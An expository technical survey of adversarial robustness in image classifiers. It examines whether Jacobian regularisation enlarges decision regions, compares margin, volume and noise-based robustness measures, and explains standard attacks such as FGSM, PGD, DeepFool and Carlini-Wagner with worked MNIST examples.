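# Decision-region size as a measure of adversarial robustness, and Jacobian regularisation as a defence

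## Decision regions, perturbations and the input-output Jacobian

An image classifier assigns every possible picture one label from a fixed list, which divides the space of all pictures into regions. A picture near the edge of its region can change label after a very small change to its pixels. For neural networks, the change needed is often too small for a person to see. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered on purpose to get a wrong label. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right label while someone searches for such alterations.

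Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, propose a defence that adds a training penalty for large derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. They claim that the penalty "pushes decision boundaries farther away from each training data point", enlarges the regions around the data (which they call "decision cells"), and so makes the network more robust to both random noise and deliberate attack.

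That is really a chain of three links:

1. Training with the penalty makes the derivatives small.
2. Small derivatives make the region around an input large.
3. A large region makes the classifier robust.

Anyone can check link 1 by computing the derivatives after training. Link 2 is a geometric claim that needs an argument, because a derivative describes the network at one point and the edge of the region may be some distance away. Link 3 depends on what "large" means, since a region can have a large volume and still have an edge close to the input on one side. Hoffman and colleagues treat larger regions and greater distance to the boundary as the same thing.

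Training a network with the Jacobian penalty and then attacking it tests whether the penalty improves robustness, but not whether it does so by enlarging the decision regions. If the network withstands the attack, larger regions might be the reason, but so might something else, such as a weak attack.

### A digit classifier

Hoffman and colleagues experiment mainly on the standard small example, recognising handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each image has 784 grey pixels in a 28 by 28 grid, with brightness from 0 to 1. An image is therefore a point in 784-dimensional space, and the valid images fill a cube with sides of length 1. Hoffman and colleagues use a modernised LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers.

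The network turns the 784 numbers into 10 scores called logits, $z_0$ to $z_9$, one for each digit. The digit with the highest logit is the predicted label. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities without changing their order. Suppose that for some image of a 4, the logit for "4" is 9.0, the logit for "9" is 6.5, the logit for "7" is 5.0, and the rest are much lower. The logit gap is then 2.5 between "4" and "9", and 4.0 between "4" and "7".

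The decision region of "4" is the set of inputs at which $z_4$ is at least as high as each of the nine other logits. For a linear classifier, each of these nine conditions gives the region a flat boundary, so the region is a convex polyhedron, as *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) points out. A neural network's regions have curved boundaries, and the region of "4" may consist of several disconnected pieces. The piece that contains a given image is that image's local region.

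The decision boundary is the surface on which two classes tie for the highest logit. (A tie between "7" and "9" at a point where "4" is well ahead of both changes nothing, so it is not part of the boundary.) The margin of an image is the distance from it to the nearest decision boundary, or in other words the size of the smallest perturbation $r$ that changes the label:

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{such that } \text{label}(x+r) \neq \text{label}(x).$$

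This formula does not use the correct label, so an image of a 4 that the network classifies as a 9 also has a margin. A wide margin therefore does not show that the classification is correct.

The margin is a distance between images, while the logit gap is a difference between scores. Closing a logit gap of 2.5 might take a large or a tiny change to the image, depending on how fast the logits change with the pixels. The two terms are easy to confuse, and the literature uses them inconsistently. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, uses "margin" for the logit gap and "local robust radius" for the distance.

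The input-output Jacobian records how fast they move. It is the matrix of derivatives of every logit with respect to every pixel,

$$J_{c;i}(x) = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}(x),$$

and for the digit classifier it has 10 rows and 784 columns, which makes 7,840 entries. A row holds the response of one logit to all the pixels, and a column holds the response of all ten logits to one pixel. If the entry for "9" and some pixel is 0.5, then brightening that pixel by 0.1 raises the logit for "9" by about 0.05. For a small perturbation $\epsilon$ of the whole image the effects add up:

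$$z(x+\epsilon) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\epsilon.$$

The approximation drops terms of second order and above. Hoffman and colleagues justify this for "sufficiently small perturbations", and how small they must be depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes near the image. Unlike a linear classifier's Jacobian, which is constant, a neural network's varies from image to image and may be quite different a short distance from the data.

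Hoffman and colleagues measure the size of the Jacobian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squares of all 7,840 entries, as do Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. The penalty reduces this norm at the training images. Both groups differentiate the logits, not the softmax probabilities.

### Norms, sizes and scales

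We have so far used "distance" without defining it. There are several ways to measure the size of a change to an image, and they give very different results when the image has many pixels.

The L2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Changing one pixel of a 784-pixel digit image from fully black to fully white has size 1.0 in both norms. Changing every pixel by 0.1 has an L-infinity size of only 0.1, but an L2 size of $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$.

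A guarantee in one norm carries over poorly to the other. If no change of L2 size up to 1.0 can alter a label, then no change of L-infinity size up to 1/28, about 0.036, can alter it, but the L2 guarantee gives no guarantee for larger L-infinity radii. This is why Zhao treats the norm and the radius as part of what it means to call a classifier robust, and a claim of robustness that states neither can't be tested.

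Distances also depend on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, report distances with brightness from 0 to 1, so turning a grey-scale pixel fully on counts as 1.0, not 255. Hoffman and colleagues rescale their digit images before the network receives them, dividing by 0.3081, so a pixel change of 0.1 becomes about 0.32. They use the original scale to measure the distances needed to fool the network.

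Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of these norms matches human perception, and use them because earlier work did. Even so, a norm lets different laboratories apply the same threat model (a precise statement of what the attacker may do).

### Noise

The mildest test uses random noise instead of an attacker. Hoffman and colleagues add noise to each pixel of a test image, drawing each value independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. They clip the resulting pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, count how many images the network still labels correctly, and repeat with larger $\sigma$.

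This test differs from the next ones only in that its noise is chosen without regard to the network. An image's label-keeping share is the probability that its label stays the same under noise of a given kind and size. This share describes typical directions around the image, whereas an attack searches for the worst direction.

### Attacks, from one step to many

An attack is a search for a perturbation that changes the label. In their usual form, the attacks below require full access to the network so that the attacker can compute its derivatives.

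The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. It starts from the loss $L$, the quantity that training tries to lower, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, keeps only the signs, and takes one step:

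$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

Each pixel changes by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. If the loss is linear, this step raises it as much as an L-infinity limit allows, because the limit applies to each pixel separately. Goodfellow and colleagues show how these small changes add up. If a linear score has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 784 pixels, the shift is $78.4\,m$, although no pixel has changed by more than a tenth of its range.

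By the chain rule, the gradient in FGSM is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's ten rows, with weights that depend on how the loss responds to each logit. Hoffman and colleagues write the attack in this form. Shrinking the Jacobian therefore tends to shrink the gradient that FGSM uses, but it may not move the decision boundary.

Carlini and Wagner stress that FGSM is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest perturbation. One can tune $\varepsilon$ afterwards to the smallest value that changes the label, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the search still runs along a single direction.

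Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves the image back inside the allowed set whenever a step has left it. For an L-infinity limit this just means clipping each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Because the gradient is fresh at each step, PGD can follow a curved loss surface that FGSM would misjudge. It can still get stuck, so evaluators often run it several times from random starting points inside the limit. On the digits, Hoffman and colleagues use steps of 1/255 and let no pixel stray more than 32/255 (about 0.125) from its starting value. Mądry and colleagues conjecture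 that an attacker who uses only gradients of the loss will not do much better than PGD. They do not rule out isolated, much worse perturbations that such a search would miss.

FGSM and PGD, in their usual form, ask whether the label changes within a fixed limit. DeepFool asks how far away the nearest boundary is. At the current point it pretends that the logits are linear. For each rival class $k$ it then estimates the L2 distance at which that class would draw level with the current label $y$,

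$$d_k = \frac{|z_y - z_k|}{\|\nabla z_y - \nabla z_k\|_2},$$

which is the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between two rows of the Jacobian. It steps to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes everything there, and repeats until the label changes. In the example of the 4, suppose the difference of rows has length 1.25 for "9" and 4.0 for "7". The estimates are $2.5/1.25 = 2.0$ for "9" and $4.0/4.0 = 1.0$ for "7". The nearer boundary belongs to "7", although "9" has the higher score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say plainly that the procedure is greedy and carries no guarantee of finding the smallest perturbation.

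The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) is after the same quantity and spends more computation on it. It comes in L0, L2 and L-infinity versions. In the notation of *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018), the L2 version looks for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right),$$

where $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit catches up with the others, and it stops falling once the target leads by $\kappa$. A change of variables keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ sets the exchange rate between closeness and success, and has to be found by trial: Hoffman and colleagues start at 0.01 and run ten rounds of binary search. The second term uses logits where many earlier attacks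 used the loss on the softmax output. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), this choice makes the attack effective against defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped earlier attacks.

AutoAttack leaves the evaluator few of these choices. It is a fixed ensemble of attacks with preset settings, run within a stated limit on perturbation size, and an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it.

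An attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size gives robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the attack. An attack that minimises distance gives a perturbation length for each image. Robust accuracy at a chosen limit is then the share of test images that the network labels correctly before the attack and whose perturbation length exceeds that limit.

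An attack can only give an upper bound on the margin. For example, if it changes a label at distance 1.3, the margin is at most 1.3. If the attack fails, the margin may be wide, or the search may have missed a nearby adversarial example. Sometimes the defence itself causes the miss by making the gradients useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist. This is called gradient masking, and it is a concern for any defence that works by making derivatives small. Only a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label, gives a lower bound on the margin.

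Adversarial training uses attacks as a defence. It perturbs the training images while the network learns, and trains the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as two nested optimisations. The inner one searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss within the allowed limit, and the outer one adjusts the network's weights to reduce that loss.

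## What the size of a decision region can mean

Hoffman and colleagues claim that the Jacobian penalty makes decision regions larger. "Larger" could refer to at least five different quantities:

- The volume of a decision region, or of the local region around an input. Either may be infinite.
- The label-keeping share of an input under a given kind of noise.
- The margin of an input in a given norm.
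- The distance from an input to the boundary along a random direction, or within a random two-dimensional slice through the input. Hoffman and colleagues use such slices to picture the regions around a test digit.
- The size or number of a network's activation regions, which are pieces of the input space on which the network computes a linear function.

Volume is a property of the whole region, while the share, the margin and the distance in a random direction are properties of an input and usually differ between two inputs in the same region. Activation regions depend on the network's internal workings and need not correspond to its labels.

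### Four regions with the same margin

Suppose that an image is a point in 784-dimensional space, at an L2 distance of 1.0 from the nearest boundary, and that pixel values are, for now, not limited to between 0 and 1. The region around the image could be a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, or it could be a slab between two parallel flat boundaries, a cube or a ball, each centred on the image. The table gives the volume of each region and the share of noisy copies of the image that keep its label when normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 is added to every pixel.

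| Region | L2 margin | Volume | Label-keeping share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 1.0 | infinite | 97.7% |
| Slab, 2.0 wide | 1.0 | infinite | 95.4% |
| Cube, side 2.0 | 1.0 | about $10^{236}$ | about $10^{-16}$ |
| Ball, radius 1.0 | 1.0 | about $10^{-653}$ | below $10^{-700}$ |

The margin is the same in all four cases, but almost everything else differs. The ranking by share also depends on the noise. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.5, all four shares are within $10^{-100}$ of 1.

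The slab is the simplest example of why a large volume does not imply a large margin. It extends without limit in 783 directions, so its volume is infinite however thin it is. If its two boundaries are 0.002 apart, no image in it has a margin above 0.001. A large margin does imply a lower bound on volume, but a very weak one. A region that gives some image a margin of 1.0 must contain the ball of radius 1.0 around that image, so its volume is at least $10^{-653}$.

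Volume is also an unintuitive measure in so many dimensions. The volume of a ball grows with the 784th power of its radius, so a radius 1% greater gives a volume about 2,400 times greater. A thousandfold gain in volume might therefore come with a change in the margin too small to matter. Nearly all of the ball's volume, 99.96%, lies in the outer 1% of its radius.

Changing a decision region close to the image can have almost no effect on the region's volume. Suppose a cone inside the ball of radius 1.0 has a different label, with its tip 0.01 from the centre and its sides at 60 degrees to its axis. In two dimensions this cone would remove about a third of the disc, and in three dimensions about a quarter of the ball. In 784 dimensions it removes less than one part in $10^{50}$, yet the margin of the central image falls from 1.0 to 0.01. An attacker who can find the tip then needs a perturbation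 only a hundredth as large as before, while random noise drawn from within the ball will almost never land in the cone.

Sampling random directions fails to reveal a small margin for the same reason. Even in the slab, where the nearest boundary is a whole flat wall, a line from the centre in a random direction typically travels tens of times the margin before reaching the wall. A random two-dimensional slice through a thin slab shows a broad band, so a region can look wide in such a picture even when its margin is small. Slices may also show separate islands that are connected outside the slice.

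### Regions that share one space

A classifier's decision regions divide up a fixed space, so no training method can enlarge all of them at once. The valid digit images fill a cube of volume 1, so the volumes of the ten decision regions inside it add up to 1, and the region for "4" can grow only if other regions shrink.

Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* that even a perfect classifier has possible inputs arbitrarily close to a boundary, because its regions have to meet somewhere. The distance from the data to the boundary can still grow for every class at once.

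For example, suppose inputs run from 0 to 1, with one training example of class A at 0.2 and one of class B at 0.8. The classifier assigns A below 0.5 and B above it, except in two short intervals. It assigns B between 0.25 and 0.30, and A between 0.70 and 0.75. Each class has a total length of 0.5, and each training example has a margin of 0.05. Removing the two exceptions leaves each class's total length at 0.5 but raises both margins to 0.3.

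The local regions around the two examples have also grown, from a length of 0.25 to 0.5 each. So Hoffman and colleagues' claim that the regions around the data get larger is at least coherent if it refers to local regions that absorb pieces containing no data. It can't be true of whole decision regions for all classes.

*Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification* (Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for dealing with slivers of this kind. For each class, Decision Region Quantification finds the point near an input where the model is most confident in that class, then searches around that point for the lowest confidence in the class. It assigns the input to the class whose lowest confidence is highest. This worst case over a neighbourhood is much more like a margin than a volume, which the method doesn't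 compute despite its name.

### Activation regions

Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. An activation region is a set of network inputs that give the same units positive outputs. Within a region, each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant, so the Jacobian is constant.

The edges of an activation region are the places where some unit switches on or off, which need not be decision boundaries. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$, one ReLU unit, and the logits $z_A = \max(0, x)$ and $z_B = 1$. The unit switches on at $x = 0$, but the label is B on both sides of that point. The label changes at $x = 1$, which is inside an activation region. Adding two identical units that switch on at $x = 5$, and whose contributions to $z_A$ cancel, creates another activation region but doesn't change the label of any input.

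Counting activation regions therefore does not measure the size of decision regions. The size of an activation region does, however, affect how far from an image its Jacobian remains valid. DeepFool's first estimate of the distance to the nearest boundary is exactly the L2 margin if the ball of that radius around the image lies within one activation region. If the ball extends beyond that region, the estimate may be too high or too low.

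### A share of exactly one

The label-keeping share and the margin are more closely related than the examples so far suggest. Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2021), in *A General Framework for Defining and Optimizing Robustness*, derive both from the same function. Let $\rho_\varepsilon(x)$ be the label-keeping share of $x$ under noise drawn uniformly from the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around it. As long as this share is exactly one, the ball contains no input with another label. As the radius grows past the margin, the share drops below one and never returns to it. Adding up the radii at which the share is one therefore gives the margin:

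$$\Delta(x) = \int_0^{D} \mathbf{1}\left[\rho_\varepsilon(x) = 1\right] d\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and $D$ is the diameter of the input space (28 for the digits).

A share of one means only that other labels occupy no volume in the ball. The ball could still contain a single adversarial point, because a point has no volume. Tibo and colleagues exclude this case by requiring the label to come from the highest of several continuous scores, a condition that ordinary networks meet. Except at exact ties, every adversarial example is then surrounded by a small neighbourhood of others.

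Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, define average-case robustness as the share of points in a ball around an input that keep its label. The input is adversarially robust when that share is one. They compare an input whose surroundings are 99% correctly classified with one whose surroundings are 1% correctly classified. Neither is adversarially robust, but random noise will rarely change the label of the first and will nearly always change that of the second.

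This works only if the noise has a maximum size. Normal noise has no maximum, so it always has some chance of moving an image into any other region. If at least two of a classifier's labels cover regions of positive volume, the share under normal noise is always below one, whether or not there are adversarial examples within the chosen distance.

### Estimating the share

The obvious way to estimate the share is to draw many noisy copies of the input, classify them and count the results. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image before the estimate settled. They propose a method that needs less computation. It starts from a linear classifier, for which a formula gives the share.

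With two classes, a flat boundary and normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and that part is also normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. The share is $\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$, so for a given $\sigma$ the margin $\Delta$ determines the share. A margin of two standard deviations gives 97.7%, as in the table above.

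With more classes the noise may cross several boundaries at once, and adding up the separate crossing probabilities would count those cases twice. Han and colleagues handle this with the multivariate normal distribution. For an input with label $t$, the share is

$$p_\sigma(x) = \Phi_{UU^\top}\left(\frac{d_1}{\sigma}, \ldots, \frac{d_C}{\sigma}\right),$$

with one entry for each of the classes other than $t$. Here $d_i$ is the distance to the boundary with class $i$, and the matrix $UU^\top$ holds the cosines of the angles between the directions perpendicular to these boundaries. The formula has to be evaluated numerically, but in nine dimensions for the digits instead of 784.

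For a neural network, the Taylor estimator replaces the logits with their linear approximation at the input. The distances $d_i$ are then those DeepFool computes in its first step. In the earlier example, the image of a 4 had estimated distances of 1.0 to "7" and 2.0 to "9". With $\sigma = 0.5$, these are two and four standard deviations, so noise crosses into "7" with a probability of 2.3% and into "9" with a probability of 0.003%. The estimated share of noisy inputs still classified as "4" is about 97.7%, and nearly all of the risk comes from "7".

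A linear approximation at one point gets worse as the noise grows. Han and colleagues' second estimator, MMSE (minimum mean-squared error), therefore averages the difference between logits over a few noisy copies (five were enough) and linearises the average. For boundaries with quadratic curvature, they prove an upper bound on the error of each estimator, and the bound for MMSE is lower. Both bounds fall when the noise is smaller or the boundary is flatter.

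They tested the estimators against plain sampling on several datasets, including CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, MMSE came closest to the sampled share, with Taylor just behind. For 50 images on a graphics processor, sampling took almost 20 minutes, MMSE 6 seconds and Taylor 2 seconds. These runtimes imply speed-ups of about 200 and 600 times, but the paper's text gives only 17 and 35.

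The softmax probability of the predicted label was a poor substitute for the label-keeping share, which can be low even when the classification is confident. The probability does not depend on the noise, and for this network it was high for most images, so it matched the share only where the noise was too weak to change many labels.

### The case for the share

The margin may be the wrong quantity to measure if the aim is protection from natural disturbances, such as measurement errors. Scher and Trügler (2022) argue this in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, using pairs of inputs. In one pair, the boundary is close to the first input, but only in a narrow range of directions. It is further from the second input but surrounds it on more sides. The two inputs have different margins, yet noise is equally likely to change the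 label of either.

For the shapes in the table, an image in the middle of the slab has a margin of 1.0 and a share of 95.4% at $\sigma = 0.5$. An image 0.845 from a single flat boundary has the same share. The image in the slab is more robust by margin, but the two are equally exposed to this noise.

Conversely, two inputs can have equal margins but different shares, because the boundary bends around one and away from the other. Robustness depends on more than the margin and the shape of the boundary, since natural noise is often stronger in some directions than in others. Scher and Trügler draw three inputs at the same distance from similar stretches of boundary, and the most robust is the one whose noise runs mostly along the boundary. The objection that the margin ignores the direction of noise applies to linear classifiers too.

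Scher and Trügler compared the two measures on two small datasets to see whether this matters for trained classifiers. They used a random forest on the Iris flower data, reduced to two classes, and a neural network on Ionosphere, a radar dataset with 32 continuous features. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test input to estimate the share and used attacks to estimate the margin. On both datasets, the measures gave partly different rankings of the inputs. Many inputs had shares close to one although their margins varied widely. This is expected, because once an input is far enough from the boundary relative to the noise, further distance barely increases the share. The measures agreed best at one particular noise level, but that level depends on the classifier and may not match the noise in an application.

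The experiments are small, and Scher and Trügler present them as illustrations. The geometric argument does not depend on them, but it does require knowing how the noise is distributed. Changing how the noise varied between features, while keeping the total variance the same, changed the estimated shares on Iris but made little difference on Ionosphere.

Han and colleagues note that the error in estimating the share by sampling depends on the number of samples, not on the dimension. With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most half a percentage point. Scher and Trügler's further claim, that sampling is bound to fail in high dimensions because no feasible number of samples can explore the whole neighbourhood of an input, is therefore too pessimistic for the share. But sampling can't distinguish a share of one from a share of $1 - 10^{-50}$, like that of the ball with the cone cut out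 of it, and only that difference matters to an attacker. Han and colleagues accept this limit and recommend adversarial robustness for security, and the share for understanding and debugging a model.

### From single inputs to a classifier

A claim about a whole classifier must combine the margins of many inputs, and the result depends heavily on which inputs are chosen. Tibo and colleagues show that averaging the margin uniformly over the input space gives a number that depends only on the geometry of the decision regions. For digits, this average would be a poor guide because nearly all points in the cube of valid images look like static. Weighting by the data distribution gives the average margin of the images the classifier will receive.

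None of these numbers measures accuracy. A classifier that labels every image a 4 has no decision boundary, so every share is one and no attack can change a label. Tibo and colleagues accept this and treat robustness and accuracy as separate properties, which they connect with a simple bound. If a classifier is right on 98% of clean images, the average label-keeping share is 97%, and the noise never changes an image's true class, then accuracy on noisy images is at least 95%. Giraudon and colleagues build correctness into the definition by giving a misclassified input a radius of zero.

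Giraudon and colleagues point out that a test set with many borderline images gives a low average margin even for a good classifier. They propose dividing each margin by a function of the loss that is large for easy images. In a linear classifier with two classes, this function equals the logit gap, and the ratio for every correctly classified image is one divided by the length of the gradient of the logit difference. They report that the margin also grows roughly in line with this function in deep networks, but this is an empirical claim that does not follow from the linear case.

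The same average margin can also result from very different spreads. If half of the images have a margin of 0.1 and half have a margin of 1.9, the average is 1.0, the same as if every image had a margin of 1.0. An attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.5 can change half of the labels in the first case and none in the second. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, therefore studies the fraction of the data with a margin no greater than a given limit, which he calls the vulnerable mass, and how it grows with the limit. Under his regularity assumptions, raising the limit by a small amount $t$ adds vulnerable mass proportional to a power of $t$. That power is one in the ordinary case, where the margin changes steadily from one image to the next. The theory is mathematical and includes no measurements on trained networks. In practical terms, for correctly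 classified images, the vulnerable mass at each perturbation limit is the fraction whose labels a perfect attack could change.

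## Random noise and the nearest boundary in high dimensions

Finding an image's margin, its distance to the nearest boundary, requires an attack, which may miss that boundary. Adding random noise and counting the label changes is much easier. That count is enough to work out the margin if the boundary is flat, but it can be badly misleading for other shapes.

### A flat boundary

As the previous section explained, an image at an L2 distance $\Delta$ from a flat boundary has a label-keeping share of $\Phi(\Delta/\sigma)$ under normal noise. The noise therefore carries it across the boundary with a probability of

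$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right).$$

Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can change the label here, and the noise as a whole is much longer than that part. With $d$ pixels, its squared length is a sum of $d$ squares that average $\sigma^2$ each, so its length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For a digit image with $d = 784$, $\Delta = 1.0$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise has a length of about 14 (between 13 and 15 in more than 99% of draws) but changes the label in only 2.3% of draws. An attacker who knows the right direction needs a length of only 1.0. Noise fourteen times as long usually fails because it is nearly parallel to the boundary.

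Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived this factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for linear classifiers. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, extended it to other kinds of noise, including noise correlated between pixels, provided the classifier's weight vector points in a random direction. This condition is needed because correlated noise that runs mostly towards the boundary is much more dangerous.

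The effect of dimension depends on what one holds fixed. If $\sigma$ stays the same, adding pixels makes the noise longer but leaves the crossing probability unchanged. If the length of the noise stays the same, the probability falls exponentially with the number of pixels. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that for noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ it is at most

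$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\Delta^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d/2}.$$

For the digit image and noise of up to twice the margin, this is about $5 \times 10^{-50}$. Sutton and colleagues conclude that finding adversarial weaknesses by random sampling takes exponentially many samples. That is right for noise of a fixed length, but at a radius of 14, a few dozen samples would usually include one that crosses this boundary.

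They also ran the comparison on trained networks, using pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They attacked each image and then drew 2,000 random perturbations around every image on which the attack succeeded. With perturbations of up to five times the attack's length, only 2.6% of these test images changed label in any of the draws. At ten times the length, 41% did (both figures are medians over class pairs). The second figure is much higher than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would allow. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 inputs, so at most one draw in ten million should cross such a boundary, and 2,000 draws should change the label of at most about one image in 5,000. Many of the images must have had a boundary closer than the attack found, or one that bends towards them. A flat boundary at about 0.6 of the attack's length would be enough to produce the 41%, so the difference in distance need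 not be large.

### Why random slices look safe

The same geometry affects pictures of decision regions. Take a random two-dimensional slice through an image whose nearest boundary is flat. The direction perpendicular to the boundary has length one, but its projection onto the slice has some shorter length $\ell$, and the boundary appears in the slice at a distance of $\Delta/\ell$. For a random slice,

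$$P(\ell^2 > t) = (1-t)^{(d-2)/2}.$$

Setting this to one half with $d = 784$ gives $\ell = 0.042$, so the median distance to the boundary in the slice is about 24 times the margin. The boundary lies within ten times the margin in only 2% of slices, and within twice the margin in about one in $10^{49}$. If the margin is 1.0, a step of length 24 in a random direction changes a typical pixel by about 0.86, so the boundary in the slice mostly runs through points that aren't valid images.

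The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) shows slices of this kind for a deep network. The boundary is very far from the image in a slice along two random directions, but close in slices along other directions, where it is flat in some cases and strongly curved in others.

A random slice, like those Hoffman and colleagues publish, therefore overstates the margin by a large factor. Random slices might still be useful for comparing two networks if both have flat boundaries, because the typical factor is the same for both. But even then, a single slice per network is weak evidence, since the factor ranges from 17 to 37 across the middle half of random slices.

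### Random subspaces and curved boundaries

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, study an attacker between these extremes, who can search freely but only within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. For a linear classifier, they prove that the smallest perturbation in the subspace that changes the label has a length of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}\,\Delta.$$

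The formula gives the margin itself when $m = d$, and the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ for a random direction when $m = 1$. An attacker confined to 250 random dimensions of the digit space needs a perturbation about 1.8 times the margin. By the theorem, this factor is between 1.5 and 2.1 with a probability of at least 95%. The formula is only rough for very small $m$: it gives about 20 for a two-dimensional slice, where the median is 24.

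Because of the square root, an attacker with access to only 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times the margin, which may still be too small to see on a large photograph.

For curved boundaries the theorem needs a condition. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls against the boundary from both sides. Let $R$ be a radius such that a ball of that size fits at every point of the boundary between two classes. The factor of $\sqrt{d/m}$ survives, with somewhat looser constants, if

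$$R \geq 5\,\zeta\,\frac{d}{m}\,\Delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is at least 1 and depends on $m$ and on the confidence required. The condition applies to each pair of classes separately, so the sharp corners where three regions meet don't violate it. It is still very demanding. For a single random direction in the digit space, $R$ has to be at least 3,920 times the margin, and in practice far more, because $\zeta$ is large when $m$ is 1.

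Trained networks seem to follow the formula anyway. On four image networks, with $m$ from a quarter to a hundredth of $d$, the average measured ratio was within 10% of $\sqrt{d/m}$. Fawzi and colleagues infer that the boundaries of these networks are nearly flat. The evidence for flatness is indirect, because they did not estimate $R$ and examined curvature only in two-dimensional sections.

When the boundary is strongly curved, robustness to noise can suggest a margin that is too large or too small. Suppose the decision region is a ball of radius 98 and the image lies 1.0 from its edge. Noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ moves the image about 14 units sideways, and over that distance the edge curves inwards by $14^2/(2 \times 98) = 1.0$, which equals the margin. About half of the noisy copies change label, compared with 2.3% for a flat boundary at the same distance.

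The tip of the cone from the previous section is 0.01 from the image. A flat boundary at that distance would change the label of 49% of noisy copies, but noisy copies almost never land in the cone.

### Inferring the margin from noise errors

If boundaries are roughly flat in practice, one can run the calculation backwards. Let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies that get a wrong label. For a correctly classified image and a flat boundary,

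$$\Delta = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) bases its argument on this formula. An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ implies an error at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, noise at this $\sigma$ has a length of about 5.5, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer to the original image than a typical noisy copy is. On this view, adversarial examples should be expected from a classifier that makes occasional mistakes under noise, even if its decision regions contain no strange pockets.

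Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction under ordinary training, training on noisy images and adversarial training. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than the formula predicted from its performance on noisy images.

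The agreement is looser for individual images. For one photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1% of noisy copies at $\sigma = 0.08$ as "miniature poodle", which predicts a boundary with that class at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any class reached "indri" at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance to the poodle boundary. A noise estimate for one class can therefore miss a much closer boundary with another.

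If noise errors and margins are so closely linked, training on noise should also help against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it does, though less than adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues found that it did not significantly reduce the share of CIFAR-10 images on which an attack could fool the network, and that it greatly reduced accuracy. Both results can be true, because a network's margins can grow while most images remain close enough to a boundary for an attack to succeed.

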